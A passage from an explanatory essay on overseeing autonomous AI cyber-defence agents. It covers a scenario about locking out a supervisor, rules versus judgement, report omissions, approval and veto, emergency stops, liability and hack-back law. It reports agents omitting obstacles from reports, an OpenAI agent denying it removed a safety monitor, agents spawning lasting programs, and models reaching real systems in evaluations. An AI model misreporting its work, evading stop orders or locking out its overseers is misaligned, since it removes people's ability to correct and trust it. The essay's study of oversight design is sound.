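Compared with doing nothing, the lockout is worthwhile at any probability above about 9%, so an agent that considered only those two options would lock the manager out at 21%. The hold is the better comparison. The lockout averts £5,000 more in losses than the hold but adds £4,800 to the cost of a mistake, so it beats the hold only when the probability is above 4,800 ÷ (4,800 + 5,000), or about 49%. An agent that overlooks milder options like the hold will therefore tend to overrate drastic ones.

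At 73% the sum favours the lockout by about £2,400, but it leaves out that the manager, unlike the analyst, can tell the agent it is wrong. The agent produced the 73% figure itself, and a mistake in it is harder to correct once the manager is locked out. An attacker who could plant alerts would also have a strong reason to target the manager with them, since the agent would then remove the person best placed to stop the attack. A company could reasonably forbid the agent, whatever the probability, to lock out anyone who supervises it unless a second person agrees.

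The case becomes harder if the manager's account then orders the agent to release the hold and stop investigating. Stopping the investigation does limited damage if the head of security already has the report, so the agent can stop even though it isn't sure who sent the order. Releasing the hold would open the database, so it makes sense for the agent to get confirmation from the head of security first. The hold expires within half an hour anyway, so the agent can't overrule a genuine order for longer than that.

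Under this arrangement, a thief with the manager's account could still switch the agent off. The alternative, an agent that ignores stop orders whenever it suspects the sender, seems worse because it could avoid obeying any order by becoming suspicious enough.

### Rules or judgement?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for explicit rules because they make a model's behaviour predictable, help when the model lacks information about the whole situation or outside safeguards, and give people something definite to criticise and test. OpenAI doesn't expect greater intelligence to make rules unnecessary, because weighing a manager's authority against a possible theft involves values as well as facts. It argues that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models become more capable and act more on their own.

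An attacker who can write to the logs can plant convincing false evidence, and a model that decides by weighing evidence may act on it. This strengthens the case for fixed rules, because an attacker gains nothing by faking reasons to break a rule that the model follows regardless of the evidence.

But attackers can learn the rules too. If the agent never restricts its supervisor, the supervisor's account becomes the best one to steal. No set of rules covers every case either, as the plan in this variant shows. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs later rulings to settle cases its drafters didn't foresee. OpenAI also accepts that some important things can't be reduced to rules, such as communicating uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

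Examples are supposed to help the model in cases the rules don't cover. In one from the October edition, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because ordering the cake would ignore the earlier request and refusing would make too much of it. The manager might similarly have told the agent months ago to hold anyone's first access to the finance database, including the manager's own. Asking about an exception would help only if the manager, rather than a thief, is at the keyboard. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model anything about difficult cases, and the lava cake example is little help with the finance database.

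Much of the disagreement over rules and judgement goes away if they are used for different decisions. A fixed rule suits the few actions that would also destroy the means of correcting a mistake, such as locking out a supervisor or deleting logs. Judgement suits the choice among smaller steps and the content of a report, where somebody can correct a mistake. If a thief steals the manager's account, for example, the agent won't lock the account by itself but will put its access on hold and alert the head of security.

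### Does trained conduct carry over?

This guidance matters only if models follow it in situations that their training didn't include. OpenAI has measured how consistently its models comply with the Spec, and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures predate the October edition and the GPT-6 models. They also cover everything from tone to safety, so a failure might only be an unsuitable style, and a company can't use the average to predict how a model would treat a suspicious manager.

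OpenAI gives several reasons why models fall short, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may produce the right output in training for an unintended reason, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, an agent might learn to leave managers' accounts alone because every manager in its training was innocent. It would pass any test with an innocent manager, but it would also leave the account alone when a thief had control of it.

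In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic used older Claude models to study which training carries over to new situations. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

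The last result suggests that if a company tries to fix its agent by training it on a few hundred lockout scenarios, the agent might do well on lockout scenarios but no better on anything else.

A theory from Anthropic may explain why the indirect training worked. On this view, the later stages of training refine a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely account for how the model behaves. Practice in giving careful advice might then make the character more careful in general, whereas training on one kind of test might teach it only how to handle that test. Other explanations might fit these results too.

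Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December assessment of the team's work at Anthropic, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since some methods can carry over well while most don't. A company choosing a model would be safer assuming Lindsey is right. It would be sensible to test the agent on cases like the manager's and to keep some of those cases out of training.

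### What agents leave out of their reports

Reporting protects the company only if the report is complete. OpenAI's standard of honesty is that a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI found that, in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

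Suppose the agent finds that the logs on the manager's computer are missing, but reports only that it found no further signs of password theft. This is true, but the head of security would assume that the agent had read the logs. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, agents misled themselves by treating an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless, whereas this omission misleads the person who has to decide what to do about the manager. The absence of the logs may also be the most important evidence in the case, because a thief using the manager's account could have deleted them.

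OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A company could likewise tell its defence agent to list every check it failed to complete, or make that list a required field in the report. The model could still write "none", so the program that checks the report should compare the list with its own record of failed tool calls. OpenAI's agent denied removing the safety monitor, which is a good reason to keep that record where the defence agent can't change it.

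## What can people still oversee, and who answers for the result?

People can approve a defence agent's actions beforehand, veto them while the agent carries them out, or review them afterwards. A hold that expires after half an hour, for example, protects the finance database only if the head of security reads the agent's message in that time. The choice of when people oversee the agent also affects who can fairly answer for a mistake.

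| | Approval before each action | Veto while the agent acts | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time it needs | Until a qualified person answers, often many minutes | Seconds or minutes, with somebody already watching | Hours or days |
| What it can prevent | The whole mistake | The rest of a long action | A repeat, and lasting harm if the action is reversible |
| How it usually fails | Nobody answers, or somebody approves without checking | Nobody is watching, so silence counts as consent | The harm is permanent, or the record doesn't explain the decision |

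The UK's NCSC uses similar categories. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, people are "in the loop" when they approve actions, "on the loop" when they monitor and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when an agent runs without human review.

### Approval, veto and review in practice

Approval can stop a mistake before it does harm, but only if somebody answers quickly. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that alerts waited an average of 55 minutes, and a median of 23, before an analyst picked them up. It also cites CrowdStrike figures showing that criminals took an average of 29 minutes, and 27 seconds at the fastest, to spread from the first computer they entered. An approval request that waited as long as other alerts would often be answered too late, so a company that relies on approval needs a faster way to reach people.

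An approver can also answer promptly without checking anything. Suppose the agent is right in 95 of 100 requests. Someone who approves all 100 is right 95% of the time, saves hours of work and leaves a log that looks like careful supervision, but lets all five mistakes through.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, lists "oversight fatigue" and overreliance on AI among the risks of using AI for defence. Vectra AI mentions a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference on measuring "rubber-stamping" by people who oversee agents. A company could test its own approvers by occasionally sending them fake requests with an obvious mistake, such as isolating a computer that has no alerts, and counting how many they refuse.

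A heavy workload makes careless approval more likely. An analyst who receives 60 requests in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each, while the median investigation in Kohgadai's survey took about 45 minutes. The analyst can't repeat the agent's investigation in that time and has to rely on its summary, which may leave out a failed check.

A veto works best on actions with many steps. Suppose the agent is isolating all 60 finance computers, one every two seconds, and an operator needs 90 seconds to notice and press stop. By then the agent has isolated 45. If it had to pause after five, the operator would have time to stop it before it isolated the other 55. A veto is of little use against one quick command, such as shutting down the database.

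Some companies may prefer to have the agent announce an action and carry it out after two minutes unless somebody objects. If the SOC is empty, the agent will go ahead anyway. Whether it may act without a reply should therefore depend on whether acting wrongly would be worse than failing to act. With the prices in the earlier example, the agent could reasonably be allowed to isolate a workstation without a reply, but not to shut down the payments database.

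Review needs the least urgency, so reviewers can be thorough, but they may look at the wrong cases. Suppose the agent takes 200 unapproved actions in a week, two of which are serious mistakes, and a senior analyst checks 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the mistakes is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199) ≈ 19%

The analyst would do better to check the most disruptive actions first, along with any that led someone to complain.

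### How teams supervise AI now

Vectra AI cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which 57% of the teams that use AI review every verdict and "only 30%" automate even low-risk actions. The survey comes from Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs and employs Kohgadai, and the research firm ViB carried it out.

The original figures show more automation than Vectra AI's wording suggests. Among teams using AI, 13% limit it to read-only work and 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30% automate low-risk actions, and 13% automate medium-risk ones too, so 43% automate at least low-risk actions. No respondent allowed AI to act without any supervision.

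These percentages appear to cover only the 40% of respondents who already run AI, or about 100 people. Even with a random sample, the 57% could be off by about ten percentage points.

Reviewing every verdict seems sensible given how often the AI is wrong. Only 30% of the teams said its verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, and 22% put agreement between 50% and 69%.

Darktrace, another security company, surveyed more than 1,500 people for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). It found that 14% let AI act independently, including some remediation, while 70% required a person's approval. The 14% is hard to compare with Prophet Security's 43% because Darktrace included respondents who don't use AI and didn't ask about low-risk actions separately.

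Answers from Darktrace's respondents also varied by job. Some 18% of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that leaders overestimate how advanced their systems are. Whoever is right, some people who report to boards seem to disagree with those who work beside the AI about what it may do.

### The governance latency gap

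There can also be too little time for anyone to approve an action, however many people are on duty. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, July 2026), a policy paper in Canada's Balsillie Papers series, calls this a "governance latency gap". It arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for the action.

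In one example, a defence system watches an electricity substation's network and detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks outside addresses and sets up decoys. Nobody approves these steps as they happen, but the system needs a person's permission to change the relays' own settings or operate physical switches.

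Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that the case breaks four assumptions behind current rules:

| Assumption | What happens at the substation | How it might apply to the finance account |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes an accountable decision | No operator chose to isolate the network | No analyst chose to disable the account |
| People escalate before a serious step | The system blocks traffic before other operators hear about it | The agent blocks the payroll provider before anyone phones it |
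| People can understand the decision as it happens | Investigators have to reconstruct it from logs | The SOC reads the agent's reasons the next morning |
| Effects stay within one jurisdiction | A neighbouring country's grid loses a connection | Staff at a foreign branch can't log in |

The substation case was constructed to expose these problems, and the paper acknowledges that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual. The case illustrates well how responsibility could become unclear, but it provides no evidence about how often that happens. The paper's definition excludes fixed playbooks, because software that follows a playbook acts quickly without choosing anything.

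The assumptions fail less completely in the finance incident, because a responder on shift could keep up with its alerts. The gap there comes partly from a staffing decision.

### Does authority move to design time?

Yazdinejad and colleagues conclude that human authority moves to the design stage. People approve the system's architecture and limits in advance, and nobody authorises each response.

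Protection relays offer some support for this, since they have long disconnected faulty lines within a fraction of a second without human approval, and engineers answer for the settings. But a relay's response depends on its settings and the current it measures, so engineers can test beforehand what each setting will do. An agent may act differently when given identical prompts, as cyber security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

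Someone who lets an agent make any reversible change to finance accounts has approved a range of responses without knowing which one it will use. That person can fairly be held responsible for making the range too wide, but it is harder to blame them for a particular rule that the agent invented six months later.

Important decisions also continue long after anyone would say that the design was finished. In this invented timeline, the agent's last action stops the payroll run:

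| When | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Accept up to £100,000 of unapproved disruption a day | The board |
| May | Allow reversible changes to finance accounts | The head of security |
| September | Install the vendor's new model | The IT department |
| Tonight, 6 pm | Leave the agent running with nobody on shift | The SOC manager |
| Tonight, 11:40 pm | Limit the finance account to 100 records an hour | The agent |

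The most important cause may be the September update, if the old model would have left payroll alone, or the decision at six o'clock, if a person on shift would have noticed the problem. Calling all of this "design time" wrongly suggests that one group of designers made a single decision.

The claim is therefore most convincing for systems that must respond within milliseconds. In slower incidents, some authority moves to the people who configure the agent and to the vendor that changes the model, and some stays with those who decide each day how much to supervise it.

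### The four principles

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators set limits on autonomous action in advance, bring in a person when a case crosses certain thresholds, keep records that third parties can audit, and coordinate with organisations across borders.

They call the limits an "autonomy envelope". Like the action envelope described earlier, it lists the permitted actions. It also names the equipment the agent must never touch, sets how long an autonomous action may last before a person must renew it, and specifies a safe state for the system to enter if something fails. The time limit is a useful addition to the spending cap. If the agent's limit on the finance account expires at 7 am, somebody has to review it before extending it.

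Their escalation rule is:

escalate and restrict the agent if *t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*<sub>C</sub>, or risk > *τ*<sub>R</sub>, or externality > *τ*<sub>X</sub>

Here *t* is time, externality is the effect on outsiders, and *T* and the *τ*s are limits that the operator sets.

Each action needs its own confidence limit. With a single limit of 60%, the agent handling the finance account would have to escalate at 8% confidence instead of isolating the workstation, even though isolation was worthwhile above about 1% at the earlier prices.

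Joining the four conditions with "or" also makes escalation common, because any one of them is enough to trigger it. If each condition applied to 10% of incidents, independently of the others, about 34% of incidents (1 − 0.9⁴) would go to a person. That could easily overload approvers, as described above. Yazdinejad and colleagues want operators to measure both unnecessary and missed escalations, which would reveal the problem.

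Escalation can also bring back the latency gap, because the agent is waiting for a person again. In the paper, the agent may instead enter a mode with less authority. How well this works depends largely on what the agent can still do in that mode. At the substation, it might keep existing blocks in place but add no new ones. For the finance account, it might keep the record limit and leave everything else alone.

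### What a useful record contains

The 2023 CSET report by Lohn and colleagues based its requirements for autonomous defence on interviews with government and outside experts. Under these requirements, the system must archive its decisions and reasons so reviewers can check whether its actions were lawful and proportionate (auditability). Operators must be able to redirect or terminate it (directability), and they must have enough up-to-date information to understand what is happening and how well it is performing (observability).

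To veto an action, an operator has to be able to see it (observability) and stop it (directability). Review depends on auditability. A system could meet all three requirements without ever asking for approval, and CSET's definition of autonomous defence includes high-stakes decisions made without prior human authorisation, as long as the agent stays within authorised bounds.

Ordinary logs record commands, but an unscripted response needs an explanation too, because there is no playbook to consult. A useful record of the limit on the finance account might look like this:

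| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Database alert at 11:32 pm, copied-password alert at 11:36 pm, no workstation logs after 11:20 pm |
| Rival hypotheses | Stolen password; analyst covering for a colleague; authorised security test |
| Probability of an attack | 21% if the alerts share a cause, 73% if they are independent |
| Options rejected | Disabling the account, because payroll runs tomorrow; waiting, because the analyst didn't answer the phone |
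| Authority | Permission of 4 May to make reversible changes to finance accounts |
| Action | No more than 100 records an hour, until 7 am |
| Expected result | Large queries stop |
| Reversal | A tested command, which the on-call engineer can run |
| Versions | The model, prompt and policy in use at the time |

A reviewer can use the rejected options to check whether the agent considered anything milder, and the authority entry to tell whether a bad decision was within the agent's powers. A bad decision within its powers may call for better evidence or a better model, while one it had no right to make may call for stricter permissions.

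The agent should write down its hypotheses and expected result before it acts, because afterwards it can produce an explanation that fits whatever happened. Even an explanation written in advance may not describe what led the model to choose the action, so the record of evidence and commands should come from other systems' logs wherever possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest looking for differences between an agent's stated intent and its actions.

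Too much detail can make a record useless. The agencies note that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which reviewers struggle to find what matters. A one-page record with links to the full logs would be easier to use. A good test, which Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest, is whether an outsider can reconstruct the decision from the record.

In Darktrace's survey, 89% of respondents said they had good visibility into the reasoning of their current AI tools, but 74% were limiting the AI's autonomy until explainability improved. Perhaps the explanations are good enough for reading an alert but not for letting the AI shut something down.

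### What governments advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Giving an agent the power to disable any account in a company would conflict with that advice.

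The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, especially those where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and pass the matter to a person. That is a sensible default for an agent that approves invoices, but a defence agent faces uncertain situations most of the time, and an attacker may take advantage of the delay.

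The Australian Signals Directorate's separate guidance on AI for cyber defence is more relevant to unscripted responses. In the May 2026 edition, the agency tells organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The guidance doesn't specify whether a company must approve each action individually or can approve a class of actions, such as temporary limits on finance accounts. If each action needs its own approval, an agent could never carry out a newly devised one by itself.

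The agency expects AI to help with incidents that no playbook covers. It suggests that AI could propose containment steps for people to review in uncertain cases, and devise recovery sequences for new kinds of incident. It also calls for human approval of any "state-changing" action, which taken literally would include isolating a workstation. A company that automates isolation would have to argue that approving the automation in advance counts as human approval.

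NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) presents the August version of this guidance. The Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies wrote it together, without a US co-author.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC takes a stricter view of live defence. He argues that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because mistakes are damaging and success is hard to measure (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He adds that for some boards, a botched defence that cuts off the company's systems is hardly better than a successful attack, and the main difference is that they can complain to the defender.

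Taken literally, this would rule out even the automatic quarantine of malicious files, which NIST suggests organisations consider. Chismon probably doesn't mean that, since the same post lists factors for judging which defensive steps are safe to automate: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating a workstation does well on most of these, whereas a firewall rule the agent has just written may be easy to reverse but hard to predict.

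### Stopping an agent in an emergency

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several AI systems had acted in ways nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. The NCSC recommends that a named person or group be responsible for each agent's activity, and that organisations always be able to stop that activity immediately.

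Turner reports that "pulling the plug" may take more than ending the agent's own program. An agent can start other programs, which may keep running after it stops, so the organisation may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the computers that run the model.

Stopping a defence agent does not undo the changes it has made. If the SOC stops it after it has changed the password for the automatic payroll job but before it has given the job the new one, payroll will fail. The company therefore needs a list of the agent's active changes and someone who knows how to reverse them. It also needs to decide how to protect the network while the agent is off, because the attacker may still be there. Going back to ordinary playbooks is an obvious choice.

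The stop control must not depend on anything the agent can disable. If operators need a company account to use it, an agent that mistakenly locks those accounts also locks operators out of the control. A drill could measure the time from the stop order to the agent's last command, and check whether anything the agent started is still running.

The NCSC also suggests that organisations run agents during office hours at first, then extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. This is sensible, but nights are when a company most needs an agent that can act alone, so the first months of use would provide little evidence of how well it performs in the situation it is meant for.

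### Who answers for a mistake?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a company would struggle to make the same argument about a defence agent.

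The main candidates for responsibility are the company that deploys the agent, the vendor, the people who designed or configured it, and the board. The positions below are general, and details vary between countries.

| Who | What they control | Largely settled | Still argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Permissions, staffing, the decision to use the agent | Still owes its staff their wages if the agent stops payroll | Whether it was careless to let the agent act alone, or to make it wait |
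| Vendor | The model, updates, default settings | Its contract determines much of what it owes the customer | Whether limits on liability cover a harmful action the agent devised |
| Designer | Thresholds, tools, tests | An employer usually pays for an employee's honest mistakes at work | How much of the agent's behaviour a designer should foresee |
| Board | Risk appetite, budget, supervision of managers | Directors have to oversee serious risks | How well they need to understand the agent |

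The dispute over CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 shows how hard it can be to settle a vendor's share of responsibility in advance. Delta Air Lines sued the company, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had changed Delta's computers without permission. A customer might make the same argument if a vendor's agent took an action that the customer's settings didn't allow.

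Governments have defined the responsibilities of boards more clearly. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cyber security, the management bodies of the organisations it covers must approve and oversee measures against cyber risk, and can be liable for failures. In March 2026, Australia added a rule to its government security manual requiring boards or executive committees to ensure that AI is controllable and supervised by people, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*.

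Companies can divide responsibility among their own staff, and the NCSC wants them to work out who owns an agent before they deploy it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. But an internal policy doesn't change what the company owes outsiders. Even if the policy makes the night-shift analyst responsible for every action the agent takes, an unpaid supplier can still pursue the company.

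Naming the analyst as the person responsible may also be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. An analyst with eight minutes, an incomplete summary and 59 other requests is in that position. The analyst can reasonably answer for ignoring a clear warning, but the manager who set the workload should answer for the lack of time.

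### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

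Most defence agents probably fall outside this duty. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but recital 55, an explanatory passage, excludes components used solely for cyber security. An agent that only protects a substation's computer network would seem to fit this exclusion, but one that also controls the protection relays might not.

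The high-risk list also covers AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, which could include the finance agent. An agent that compares an analyst's logins with past activity to detect intruders arguably isn't evaluating the analyst as a worker. That argument would be weaker if the company also used the results in disciplinary decisions.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed uses, until December 2027 at the latest, so companies should check the date in the current text. Any company could still use Article 14 as a checklist, since an agent that nobody can override or stop is dangerous whether or not it counts as high-risk.

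### Acting on other people's computers

Suppose the agent finds that the attacker has copied the payroll file to a rented server, and that the malware on the workstation contains the server's password. The agent could log in and delete the file. This might protect every employee's bank details, but the company has no right to access the server.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has similar prohibitions. Neither contains a general exception for victims who "hack back". US legislators proposed a limited one in 2017 and again in 2019, but it didn't become law. Even the FBI obtained a court order in 2021 before it removed attackers' software from hundreds of privately owned email servers.

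| Agent's action | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attacker's server at the company's own firewall | Generally lawful, though a contract may restrict it |
| Puts a decoy file in the finance database | Generally lawful |
| Uses a decoy that reports its location when someone opens it elsewhere | Argued, because the file runs a function on another person's computer |
| Logs in to the payroll provider with the analyst's password | Unauthorised unless the provider has agreed |
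| Deletes the stolen file from the attacker's server | Unauthorised without the owner's consent or a legal power |

The restriction also has a practical basis, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over from somebody else. The rented server might belong to a dental practice that is another victim, and the agent could delete patient records by mistake or destroy evidence that the police need. CSET likewise limits its vision of autonomous defence to the organisation's own network. It is safer for the agent to save the evidence and prepare a report for the hosting company and the police.

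It is less clear who commits an offence if the agent enters the server without being told to. Computer misuse offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and the company's staff may not have known about the intrusion until the next morning. They would be in a weaker position if they had given the agent unrestricted internet access after seeing it try something similar in a test. In the UK, recklessness can be enough for the offence of impairing a computer. It is still debated how courts will apply these tests to an agent's own decisions. The company might also face a civil claim even if nobody had committed a crime.

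Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A defence agent that finds passwords during an investigation could do the same, which is a good reason to use network controls as well as instructions to stop it from logging in to outside systems.

### When the effects cross a border

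An agent can also cause harm abroad without entering anyone else's computer. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a grid operator whose system isolates a substation and disrupts supply in a neighbouring country. The neighbour might see this as a hostile act, even though no official ordered it.

International norms on cyber operations mostly concern the conduct of states, while private companies run much of the infrastructure. Under these norms, states shouldn't knowingly allow their territory to be used for harmful cyber acts. Governments disagree about whether this is a binding legal duty, and it is hard to apply to a defensive action that nobody in government knew about. National laws can also overlap. If the finance company's agent in Manchester logged in to a payroll server in Texas, the company might face investigators in both countries.

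Yazdinejad and colleagues want neighbouring operators to agree in advance which autonomous actions are acceptable, and to notify each other when an action may have effects across the border. This seems practical for electricity grids, because the operators know their neighbours and already coordinate. The finance company can't make such agreements with every business whose traffic it might block, but it could make them with its bank and payroll provider.

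The NCSC recommends making an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace to its owner, for instance by using internet addresses they can look up or adding identifying details to its messages. An attacker could copy those details to impersonate the agent, so a foreign company that saw a suspicious login would still need to phone the finance company and ask it to check its logs.
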